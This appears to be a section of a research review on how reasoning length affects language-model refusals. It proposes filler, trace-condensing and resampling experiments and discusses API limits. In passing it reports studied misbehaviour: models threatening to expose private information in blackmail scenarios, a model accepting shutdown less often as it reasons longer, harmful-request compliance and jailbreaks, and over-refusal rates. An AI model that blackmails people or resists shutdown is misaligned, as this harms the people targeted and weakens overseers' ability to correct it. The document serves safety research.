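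However, dots allow fewer sequential steps of computation than written reasoning does. A hundred dots in the prompt give a 40-layer model 100 more positions, but it processes them in parallel, so no chain of dependent steps is longer than 40. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning, it feeds each one back in at the first layer before choosing the next, so a chain could run through as many as 4,000 steps. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji et al., 2023) draws this distinction for pause tokens, special tokens that give a model extra positions before it answers.

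A longer chain of reasoning only helps if its tokens carry information forward, such as "the user doesn't own the shed". The benefit of extra computation therefore depends partly on the content of the tokens, so the computation and content explanations overlap. A test that replaces the reasoning with dots can measure only the part of the benefit that doesn't depend on content.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that extra computation can matter. With enough pause tokens, a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can do some calculations that it can't do without them. In an experiment, two-layer networks learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones when they had pause tokens, but struggled without them. These results don't show whether existing models use extra tokens this way.

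### Filler tokens in practice

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that two early chat models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common question-answering and mathematics tests with and without meaningless filler text. Models trained for the study did learn to use filler on algorithmic tasks, but only with detailed supervision. Goyal and colleagues also found that pause tokens improved performance when a model's initial training included them.

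Newer models can use filler without such training. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately rose from 45% to 51% when filler, such as a count from one upwards, came between the problem and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains in open models too. On questions that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question did not help. The compute account predicts this, as a commenter on Redwood Research's post explained, because the computation at a token's position can't use anything that comes after it.

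Filler can also help or harm for other reasons. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in computer code, and found that filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. But the effect depended on the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered multiplication accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when there were five or ten. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones.

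In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. Qwen3-235B still did better at multiplication with filler when it had no worked examples, so the gain couldn't have come from extra computation on the question. Filler also changes token positions and how the model distributes its attention, and Baherwani and colleagues don't attribute the gains to calculation alone.

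The benefit may also be limited to certain tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) found that filler had almost no effect across several benchmarks combined. Repeating the question once helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models a little, and repeating it up to 50 times helped no more than that. If too little computation were holding these models back in general, filler should have helped too.

### The same reasoning in more words

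In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied longer traces that models wrote themselves. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same mathematics problems, then paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

| Models | Change in accuracy from the longer trace (95% interval) |
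|---|---|
| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 points (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| 5 DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | +1.9 points (+1.0 to +2.7) |
| 5 models without reasoning training | +0.4 points (−1.6 to +2.3) |

Without matching the plans, longer traces appeared to reduce accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, because the model wrote longer traces on its harder attempts. Matching the plans removed almost all of this correlation. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead, the figure rose to 3.2 points for the DeepSeek models and stayed close to zero for the independently trained models.

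Wang and Reid also had a model label the extra text in the longer traces without knowing which answers were right. In pairs where only one trace succeeded, checking an answer was more common in the extra text when the longer trace was the successful one. Restating or elaborating was no more common in those cases than when the shorter trace succeeded. This suggests that whether extra tokens help depends on what they contain, which supports the content account.

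However, comparing only traces with matching plans leaves out any cases where longer reasoning helps by leading the model to a better plan. This would be a serious problem in a safety test, where the plan is often the decision itself. Two traces that both plan to refuse will nearly always end in refusal, whatever their lengths.

### Padding and compressing a trace

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models a correct but incomplete solution to a school mathematics problem and had them answer immediately. One version of the solution averaged about 19 words, another averaged about 139, and a third was the 19-word version padded to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning.

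| Model | Padded version compared with 19 words | 139 words of reasoning compared with padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

More reasoning helped every model, while padding did little. Wang and Reid conclude that padding recovered none of the benefit, which is slightly too strong for Mistral-7B, where it recovered about a sixth of the 29.6-point gain. Mistral-7B had the most room to improve, since it got only 48% right with the 19-word version. Qwen3-30B-A3B already got 97% right, so extra calculation could hardly have helped it. All six models were also given most of the solution at the start, which left little to calculate.

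Wang and Reid also shortened models' own traces from about 300 words to about 27 while keeping the steps, and found no measurable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. A test of that size could miss a loss of a few percentage points. The result still suggests that the model didn't need most of the words once it had found the solution, though it may have needed them to find it.

Changing a trace's content had a much larger effect. When Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with a wrong one, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points on the school problems. On common-sense questions, models scored 9 to 34 points lower with a wrong step in the trace than with no reasoning. Wordier traces also made two of four models slightly less accurate on those questions. Judging whether a request is harmful may be closer to common sense than to arithmetic, so the mathematics results may not carry over to safety.

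### The missing test on refusals

These filler and verbosity studies all measure accuracy. As of October 2026, no published test appears to replace a reasoning trace with neutral text of equal length and measure how often the model refuses.

The closest result comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, in which Ri and colleagues found that forcing models to reason past their natural stopping point had little effect on safety. This is evidence against the view that extra computation always changes safety. But the experiment doesn't isolate computation, because the models had already decided and the extra tokens contained their own reasoning rather than neutral text.

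Filler might help more with some harmful requests than with others. A plain request for help with a burglary requires little computation. When a harmful aim is spread across a long text, the model has more to work out, and it could use a filler position to combine two separate fragments. If there are several fragments and each depends on the one before, the model may have to write down what it finds along the way, and filler would then help much less than reasoning.

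### Changing what the trace says

Much more of the safety evidence concerns what the reasoning says than the extra computation. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for a request about identity theft, then restarted the model from each sentence 15 times. Two sentences of similar length and nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1. A Qwen model distilled from the same larger model scored 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two sentences.

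Extra calculation can't explain a difference that large between two sentences of similar length. But the sentences differ in meaning, since one presents the question as something the model is working out for itself and the other as something a person has asked it. That may matter because the second refers to the user. It can't be the whole explanation, because a third sentence that also presented the question as the model's own scored only 0.18. Yamaguchi and colleagues had also picked the prompt from those on which different traces led to different outcomes, so most requests will be less sensitive to the opening sentence.

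*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that changing only the punctuation and spacing of a short opening cue can greatly change how often a model without safety training gives harmful responses. Since the cue still means the same thing, a change in wording may affect refusals through the habits it triggers rather than through its meaning.

Ri and colleagues tested methods that add text about safety to a model's reasoning. One method puts a five-word sentence about safety at the start of the trace. Another, SafeRemind, inserts up to three reminders to consider whether the request could be harmful.

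| | Qwen3-8B: harmful compliance | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal | Olmo-3-7B-Think: harmful compliance | Olmo-3-7B-Think: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 86.9% | 6.0% | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Reminders | 80.8% | 11.0% | 32.5% | 44.9% |
| Opening sentence | 68.2% | 13.5% | 30.7% | 49.1% |

Five words add almost no computation, so the change must come from the sentence's meaning or from the disruption of inserting it. Testing a neutral five-word sentence in the same place would separate these two explanations. Over-refusal rose in every case, so the text seems to have made the models more cautious but not clearly better at judging requests.

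Adding the opening sentence didn't make the models deliberate more, either. With it, Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning had fewer swings that changed the likely outcome, down from 0.19 per trace to 0.03. This fits early commitment, since the added sentence seems to settle the outcome before the model has written much of its own reasoning.

### Separating the text from the model's internal state

A trace could match the answer without influencing it if the model's internal state produced both. Yang, Meier and colleagues separated the effect of the trace from that of the internal state in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They changed the internal state to favour compliance, and with that change in place they kept the original trace, removed it or let the model write a new one. They then undid the change and had the model answer from the new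 trace.

| Internal change | Reasoning trace | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | New | 94% |
| No | New | 48% |

The internal change raised compliance much more without the original trace, which shows that the trace supported refusal. Replacing its text with the new text raised compliance by 48 points without the internal change and 55 points with it. The internal change raised compliance by 39 points with the original text and 46 points with the new text. In this model, the text and the internal state had separate effects of similar size.

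The result for the new text alone is the most useful because the researchers changed only the trace. However, the old and new traces may differ in length, so the result does not perfectly isolate the effect of content. Yang, Meier and colleagues noticed that the original traces dwelt on ethical reasons and the new ones left them out, but they did not test whether those reasons caused the refusals. They also tested only one model, and their automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of a small sample.

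### Content can matter without explaining the effect of length

These experiments show that what a trace says can change a model's answer. Content can explain why safety changes with reasoning length only if it also changes as traces get longer.

Suppose a model helps with 10% of harmful shed requests when its trace mentions that the shed belongs to a neighbour, and with 60% when it doesn't. Content then matters a great deal, but the effect of length depends on how often long traces mention the neighbour:

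| Trace length | Traces that mention the neighbour | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 tokens, if mentions are no more common | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 tokens, if mentions are more common | 80% | 20% |

More generally, if a share *s*(*L*) of traces of length *L* mention the neighbour, and the model complies at rate *a*(*L*) after those traces and *b*(*L*) after the rest, overall compliance is

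*s*(*L*) × *a*(*L*) + (1 − *s*(*L*)) × *b*(*L*).

Under the content account, length acts mainly through *s*. Under the compute account, it acts through *a* and *b*, so compliance changes even among traces with the same content. If compliance at 4,000 tokens were 12%, the rise in mentions would explain a fall from 40% to 20%, but not the remaining 8 points. Those could come from extra computation or from content that the researcher had not recorded.

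Yamaguchi and colleagues' work on opening sentences provides the most striking evidence that content matters, but it can't explain any change in safety with reasoning length found under budget forcing. The model writes its opening sentence before the researchers cut or extend the trace, so the sentence can't change with the imposed length.

A model receives its reasoning-effort setting before it starts to write, so high effort could change the opening sentences of the trace. Those sentences could change the answer even if the rest of the trace had no influence, and an apparent effect of length would then be an effect of the setting. Researchers could check this by swapping the opening sentences between low-effort and high-effort traces and letting the model continue.

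### Why inserted text can mislead

Experiments that test whether the content of the reasoning or the extra computation matters usually insert off-policy text, which the model didn't generate itself, into a trace. This text can have an effect just because it is out of place.

The content of the reasoning sometimes has little effect on what the model does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which models threaten to expose private information. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, which should discourage the threat. The effects were close to zero whether the sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. The researchers also sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, and some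 eliminated the threats.

Macar and colleagues think the model often ignores or corrects sentences that don't fit what came before. An experiment with handwritten text could therefore wrongly suggest that content doesn't matter. Even a sentence the model wrote itself can be off-policy if it comes from another trace.

In other cases, the model follows the inserted text when it shouldn't. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked, most of the models could tell that empty rambling or a solution to a different problem was unhelpful. Yet inserting either one into their reasoning made their answers less accurate, and the models often carried on with the irrelevant problem. Larger models were worse than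 smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages.

The empty rambling was not neutral, although it was meant to contain nothing useful. One example includes a statement that the problem has been worked through and ends with a statement that the answer follows, which could lead a model to answer too soon. Filler for a refusal test could have a similar flaw. For example, "Let me work out how to help" contains no facts about the request but still implies that the model will comply.

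A model may also detect that someone has altered its reasoning trace. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether eight models can detect that someone else wrote part of their earlier replies. A model that detects the change might refuse because it treats the inserted text as an attack, and the researcher could then wrongly attribute the refusal to extra computation.

Summaries have the same problem, because a summary can keep the meaning of a trace and still be text that the model would not have written at that point. In a pilot test, Wang and Reid checked whether a model would accept the first token of each of 335 wordier rewrites of reasoning traces. It rejected all of them, including those it had written itself in response to a different prompt.

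### Summaries and neutral text

The content and compute accounts make opposite predictions about two replacements for a long trace. Suppose harmful compliance on the shed requests falls from 40% after 200 tokens of reasoning to 20% after 4,000. If one account were the whole explanation, a researcher should find roughly these rates:

| Text before the answer | If content matters | If calculation matters |
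|---|---|---|
| The model's own 4,000-token trace | 20% | 20% |
| A 100-token summary of that trace | 20% | 40% |
| 4,000 tokens of neutral text | 40% | 20% |

The summary should stop before the model's decision. A summary that ends "so I should refuse" would probably make the model refuse under either account, because it gives the model the result of any earlier computation. Even a summary without the decision may pass on some of what the model worked out, so it is best to run both tests.

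To control for the strangeness of inserted text, the researcher could also summarise the 200-token traces in 100 tokens. Both sets of summaries would be equally short and about equally out of place, so any difference in their effects would have to come from their content.

If neutral text reduced compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 20%, that would be good evidence for the compute account, provided the model didn't also start refusing more harmless requests. The dilution account predicts that neutral text would raise compliance. If compliance stayed at 40%, the result would be harder to interpret, because dilution could have cancelled a benefit from extra computation, or the model might have needed to write down its intermediate conclusions, which it can't do in neutral text.

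## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

No single experiment can separate all five explanations, because every intervention leaves at least two of them predicting the same result, but a combination can separate them much better. The table covers seven interventions on a model whose harmful compliance changes when researchers impose a longer reasoning trace. "Flattens" means the slope of harmful compliance against trace length moves towards zero, "stays" means it remains about as steep, and a dash means the explanation predicts nothing definite. Resampling doesn't alter the slope, so the last row describes how the likely outcome changes along a trace.

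| Intervention | Intent inference | Loophole search | Drift | Compute | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose openly | Flattens | Mostly stays | Stays | — | Stays at zero |
| Make the rule exact | Stays, if purpose still matters | Flattens | Stays | — | Stays at zero |
| Use neutral text of equal length | Flattens | Flattens | Stays | Stays | Stays at zero |
| Condense the long trace | Stays | Stays | Flattens | Flattens | Stays at zero |
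| Repeat the request at the end | — | Stays | Flattens only under dilution | Stays | Stays at zero |
| Add safety training on long traces | — | — | Flattens or starts later | — | Stays at zero |
| Resample from successive points | Turns where the trace names a purpose | Turns towards compliance at an excuse | Gradual change | Gradual change | No change after the opening |

The drift column covers the absolute-length and dilution versions. It leaves out a return to earlier habits, which acts through what the model writes, so its effects would often look like those of content. The compute account has dashes in the first two rows because it doesn't specify what the extra calculation is about, though a stated purpose or an exact rule leaves less to work out and might therefore flatten the slope. The dashes for safety training are there because the effect depends on what the examples teach.

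Early commitment predicts a slope of zero only if the traces open in the same way. Yamaguchi and colleagues' two nearly identical opening sentences led to opposite outcomes. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that a model without safety training gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time with one cue and 42.4% with another, although the cues differed only in the punctuation and spacing around "Okay". Researchers should therefore use exactly the same opening in every version of the experiment they compare.

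### False claims and invented excuses

Suppose harmful compliance with the shed requests rises from 20% to 35% as traces get longer. The cause could be a user's false claim to be a locksmith or an excuse the model invented.

If the prompt states the user's true purpose ("I want to take my neighbour's tools"), the model doesn't have to infer it, so any effect of reasoning length on safety that comes from inferring the purpose should disappear. The loophole-search explanation predicts that most of the effect will remain, because the model can still call the instructions educational or fictional.

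An exact rule should have the opposite effect. However, a rule against explaining locks "whoever is asking and whatever the reason" makes the purpose irrelevant, so it would flatten the slope even if intent inference were the right explanation. A better rule for this comparison would be: "Explain how to open a lock only if the evidence in the conversation suggests that the user has a right to open it. Facts that the conversation doesn't contain are not evidence." The model would still have to weigh the user's claims, but it could not assume without evidence that the user is a locksmith.

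*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* comes closest to the stated-purpose test, because it presents the same harmful aims both whole and in fragments. Its harmless control tasks are also worth copying. But it compares effort levels only on the fragmented requests, so it doesn't show how safety changes with effort when the aim is stated.

Adding that arm with gpt-oss-120b would reveal little, because the model already gave safe answers to 98% to 100% of the stated requests. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model was safe on only 72% of them, which leaves room for that rate to rise or fall. It is also an open model, so researchers can set its trace length directly.

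OpenAI's study of o1-preview and o1-mini is still the closest work on exact rules, but the task changed along with the rule. No published study appears to vary trace length under both kinds of rule for the same request.

### Separating content from length

Suppose a model's traces usually run to about 4,000 tokens. It complies with 20% of harmful requests after a full trace and with 30% when researchers cut the trace at 1,000 tokens. Two more arms can help explain the difference:

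- **Condensed:** a summary of the full trace, 1,000 tokens long, that keeps the opening sentence and stops before the decision.
- **Neutral text:** the first 1,000 tokens of the trace, followed by 3,000 tokens of text that has nothing to do with the request.

The four arms now pair the content of the short trace and the content of the long trace with both lengths. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of harmful compliance, with one exception:

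| Cause of the fall from 30% to 20% | Short trace | Long trace | Condensed | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Compute | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Drift through absolute length | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Content, partly offset by dilution | 30% | 20% | 12% | 38% |

Dilution alone can't lower compliance, because it weakens the influence of the harmful request. In the last row, dilution at 4,000 tokens raises compliance by 8 percentage points, while the content of the long trace lowers it by 18. The condensed arm has that content without the dilution, so its compliance is 12% (30 − 18). The neutral-text arm has the dilution without that content, so its compliance is 38% (30 + 8). Comparing only the short and long traces would show a net drop of 10 points but not the two opposing effects.

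The exception is that the compute and absolute-length drift explanations predict the same rates, since both depend on the number of tokens. Safety training on longer traces could separate them, because it should delay only drift.

In each row, the changes in the condensed and neutral-text arms add up to the total change of 10 points, but real results may not. If both arms gave 30%, the model might need the content and the extra tokens together, for example because it has to write down one conclusion before it can reach the next. Alternatively, the summary might have left out something important.

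The padding experiment by Wang and Reid had nearly the same arms, but it measured accuracy in school mathematics. Their work also shows how hard it is to check that two texts have the same content. They used a language model and a program informed by the calculation steps as judges. On arithmetic tasks, the program accepted wordy rewrites 18 to 32 percentage points less often than concise ones, while the language model accepted them 2 to 34 points more often. Either judge alone could bias a comparison between lengths.

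The choice of writer may also matter. Wordier versions of OLMo-2-7B's solutions to the school problems raised its accuracy by 0.6 points over concise ones when OLMo-2-7B did the rewording, and by 4.1 points when Qwen3-32B did, though Qwen3-32B's wordy versions also tended to be longer. A refusal study should use at least two judges and two writers, and summarise the short traces as well as the long ones.

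*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) studies safety in models with shortened reasoning, but its shortening methods change the models' parameters. The paper suggests that this retraining may overwrite safety training, or that a shorter trace may give the model less chance to reconsider. It leaves both ideas for future work. Condensing the reasoning trace without retraining the model would test the second idea alone.

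Adding neutral text to traces would also help interpret a correlation in *RAPO*. *RAPO* found that safety reasoning made up a larger share of traces that ended in refusal than of those that ended in a successful jailbreak. Neutral text lowers that share without changing the amount of safety reasoning, so if adding it made refusals rarer, the share would affect refusal independently of the amount.

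### When neutral text makes a model less safe

Suppose a researcher replaces the whole trace with 4,000 tokens about gardening, and compliance is 38%, compared with 30% after a short trace. Dilution could explain the increase. But the model has also lost the safety reasoning in the short trace, and the gardening text is off-policy.

Keeping the short trace before the neutral text, as in the worked example, avoids losing the trace's content. To test whether the strangeness of the gardening text raises compliance, the researcher can replace it with irrelevant reasoning that the model wrote itself, such as its work on a harmless puzzle. If compliance is still 38%, strangeness is a much less likely explanation. If it falls back to 30%, something about the gardening text probably caused the increase.

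Copying such reasoning from another trace may not be enough, though. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces about blackmail, 27.6% of those taken from the same model's other traces had no effect on the nearby text, compared with 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of sentences the model generated at that point in the trace. The best control would therefore have the model write the irrelevant reasoning within the trace being tested. Zhao and colleagues come close to this. They found that an internal refusal signal weakened as a model's own unrelated reasoning grew longer, but only for harmful requests.

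Reasoning about a puzzle is a good control for drift but a poor test of the compute account, because the model may use the extra computation on the puzzle and have none left for the request. Dots or counting leave the model freer to work on the request but are stranger text, so testing both explanations requires both kinds.

### Repeating the request and training on long traces

Repeating the request just before the answer should undo a rise in compliance caused by dilution, but not one caused by absolute length.

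Chen and colleagues ran the clearest version of this comparison, but on safety classifiers rather than reasoning models. The classifiers detected 73.7% of unsafe prompts when the unsafe passage made up at least half the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. When copies of the passage filled the text, attention to it was higher at the longest length than at the shortest, so length alone did not reduce attention.

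Wu, Xiong and colleagues compared three additions after the trace in reasoning models: the original input, a fixed reminder to refuse harmful requests, and a short summary of the request with an instruction to check whether it was safe. The fixed reminder gave the best average result on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. It didn't mention the request, so it couldn't have worked by restoring the request's share of the text. A model may become more cautious when told to be careful just before it answers.

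A cleaner test would add a plain summary of the request, without any instruction or jailbreak, after both short and long traces. An unrelated sentence of the same length would serve as a control. Dilution predicts that the summary will help much more after 4,000 tokens than after 1,000, while a general increase in caution should appear at both lengths.

Safety training on long traces is harder to interpret because training changes much else about a model. Ri and colleagues applied nine defences, six of them based on training, to four models, and none of the 36 combinations lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples, reduced harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised it in GPT-OSS-20B from 26.5% to 71.7%.

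Comparing a model before and after long-trace training would mix any effect of length with other effects of the training. The L1 models from Balaji and colleagues, the closest test so far, therefore need a counterpart trained on short traces. Both sets of traces should come from the same source, because in Ri and colleagues' tests, training on outside traces lowered the AUROC of the first-token probe by 0.11, while training on the model's own traces left the early signal largely intact.

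*Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, which is another way to cover the later parts of a trace. In one of its examples, however, the trained model never began the unsafe reasoning. Training aimed at the middle of a trace had apparently changed how the trace started, so a safety improvement at long lengths would not show that drift was the original problem.

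### Sudden turns and gradual change

Resampling shows where in a trace the outcome changes. Suppose the refusal rate among continuations is 20% after each of the first 12 sentences and 80% after the thirteenth, which states that the shed belongs to a neighbour. That jump would be good evidence for intent inference. A steady climb from 20% to 80% over 40 sentences would fit compute or absolute-length drift better.

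However, a gradual change doesn't rule out content as the cause. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, cut them after each sentence, and had the model continue from there without the hint. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually grew gradually as more of the trace was kept. The content of many slightly biased sentences can therefore produce a smooth curve.

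Averaging can also make sudden turns look gradual. If 50 traces each turn suddenly but at different sentences, their average will change smoothly. Averaging alone doesn't explain the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, because Yamaguchi and colleagues also saw it in individual traces. But they took only ten samples at each point, so with rates near 50%, two neighbouring points would have to differ by about 44 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 100 samples, as Ri and colleagues used, about 14 percentage points would be enough. Testing each sentence of a 40-sentence trace at the usual 5% significance level would still produce about two false turns on average, so researchers should confirm any apparent turn with new samples.

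The 100 samples also make Ri and colleagues' evidence for early commitment fairly precise for individual sentences. Their separate variance figure is stricter than it looked earlier because they multiply the variance by four. An 80-to-20 split therefore scores 0.64, not 0.16, and a score of 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. But because 0.2 is an average, it could also mean that most cut traces had a settled outcome and a minority were still undecided.

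Resampling a sentence once isn't enough to show that it caused a turn in the reasoning, because the model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentences in the blackmail traces seemed about equally important. When they counted only traces in which the idea never returned, sentences about planning the blackmail mattered more, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The same method could show whether invented locksmiths cause compliance or merely accompany it.

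### How many prompts a test needs

In the worked example, the difference to detect is 30% against 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent prompts. With only 100 prompts per arm, the smallest difference that a study could reliably detect would be about 17 percentage points.

Several of the tests check whether one effect depends on another condition, which requires more data than measuring a single effect. For example, longer reasoning might lower compliance by 10 points when the purpose is unstated and not at all when it is stated. Comparing those two effects involves four uncertain rates instead of two, which roughly doubles the variance, so each of the four cells needs about 580 prompts. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about four times as many.

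Using the same prompts in every arm can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of independent questions a paired comparison like this requires. If longer reasoning changes the response from compliance to refusal on 13% of prompts and from refusal to compliance on 3%, about 118 prompts would be enough to detect the 10-point difference.

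Sampling the same prompt many times doesn't replace having many prompts. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the second answer provides little new information. For *m* answers to each prompt with correlation *r* between them, the total number of answers is worth only

(number of answers) / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Consider 29 prompts with ten answers each. If *r* is 0.8, the 290 answers are worth about 35 independent ones.

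*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives an example of this correlation in accuracy tests. On problems where a first trace overthought and ended up wrong, 23.8% of new traces did the same, compared with 2.1% on problems where the first trace stayed correct. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.22, which would make the 290 answers equivalent to roughly 100 independent ones. The correlation for refusals could be much higher, since early commitment predicts that many requests nearly always get the same response.

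Paraphrases of a request cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with it by resampling whole questions when estimating uncertainty, which keeps all versions of a question together. It cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A standard error half its true size makes 290 answers look as informative as 1,160.

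Repeated samples are still the right way to estimate the refusal rate at one point in one trace, because continuations from the same point are independent given the text so far. But they can't show whether the result holds for other requests.

A study with many arms is also more likely to find a difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can correct for this as well as for repeated samples. With five comparisons, a stepwise correction like its default would test the strictest one at a 1% significance level, which raises the number of prompts needed per arm from 290 to about 430.

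Early commitment predicts no difference between short and long reasoning, so testing it requires a different sample-size calculation. A small study that finds no difference doesn't support it, because the study could have missed a real one. With compliance at 30% in both arms, researchers would need about 360 prompts per arm to show that any difference is smaller than 10 points, and about 1,440 to show that it is smaller than 5. They should also run the short arm twice. If more prompts change outcome between the short and long arms than between the two short runs, longer reasoning is having an effect that doesn't appear in the averages.

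### The smallest useful set of tests

A study could begin with the four arms of the worked example, using both harmful and harmless requests to measure over-refusal too. With 290 of each in every arm, it would need 2,320 answers. Most of these arms require editing the trace, which is mainly possible with open models.

The results would determine the next step:

- **The condensed trace keeps the effect of the long one.** Content matters, so the next test should separate intent inference from loophole search. If compliance fell with length, researchers should repeat the short and long arms with the purpose stated. If it rose, they should use the rule that excludes invented facts.
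- **Neutral text reproduces the effect.** Length matters, so researchers should replace the neutral text with the model's own irrelevant reasoning, then repeat the request at the end. Training new models is worth the cost only if compute and absolute-length drift both remain plausible.
- **The short and long traces give the same results.** Researchers should check that the study was large enough to rule out a meaningful difference. They should also try requests whose purpose is harder to find before concluding that the model commits early.

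Full resampling takes a lot of compute, since taking 100 samples after each sentence of one 40-sentence trace means generating 4,000 answers. Researchers can leave it until smaller tests have shown that the content of the reasoning matters and they want to know which sentences are responsible.

This set also gives every explanation a way to fail:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
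|---|---|
| Early commitment | The full trace and its first 1,000 tokens lead to clearly different rates |
| Intent inference | The slope is just as steep when every request states its purpose |
| Loophole search | Compliance still rises with length under a rule that excludes invented facts |
| Drift | Adding the model's own irrelevant reasoning to a short trace changes nothing |
| Compute | The condensed trace matches the long one, and neutral text adds nothing to the short one |

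The early-commitment result would also count against the looser version, because the first 1,000 tokens are a quarter of the full trace and that version predicts that the outcome settles within about the first fifth. A failure in any row would apply only to the model and requests studied.

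## What has been tested on closed models

Most of the tests in the previous section require researchers to read a reasoning trace, cut it at a chosen point or replace part of it. They can do this with an open model because they run it on their own machines. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders reach it through an API, which takes a prompt and some settings and returns an answer. The API's features largely determine which explanations outsiders can test.

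### What the APIs allow

Outside researchers fully control their own prompts, so they can state the user's purpose, make a rule precise, add filler or repeat the request. They have much less control over the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (as of June 2026), Google's guide to the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Thinking* (November 2026) describe similar limits.

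| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of reasoning | Effort level | Effort level, or a token budget on some older models | Thinking level for Gemini 3, token budget for Gemini 2.5 |
| Turning reasoning off | Some models | Some models | Some Gemini 2.5 models |
| Count of reasoning tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Readable reasoning | Summary only | Summary only | Summary only |
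| Reasoning sent back in later turns | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Trace length can vary within a single effort level. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level, and Claude may skip reasoning entirely on easy inputs at lower levels. A plain harmful request and a disguised one can therefore produce traces of very different lengths at the same level.

Older closed models sometimes give researchers more control over reasoning length than newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts any budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens, while Gemini 3 models offer at most four levels. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject token budgets. Gema and colleagues used token budgets to show that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown less often as it reasoned for longer. Repeating the test on a current Claude model would require using effort levels instead.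 Anthropic also doesn't let users turn reasoning off for Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which rules out a baseline without reasoning.

A limit on total output can't replace budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. If an OpenAI model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the API returns an incomplete response, sometimes with no visible answer. A scorer who counted these empty responses as refusals would wrongly conclude that less reasoning made the model safer.

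### The effort setting can change the prompt

Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, along with the token budget on models that accept one. Raising the effort therefore changes Claude's prompt as well as how long it reasons. Higher effort can also make the final answer longer and more detailed, which a scorer might rate as more harmful even if the decision to comply was the same.

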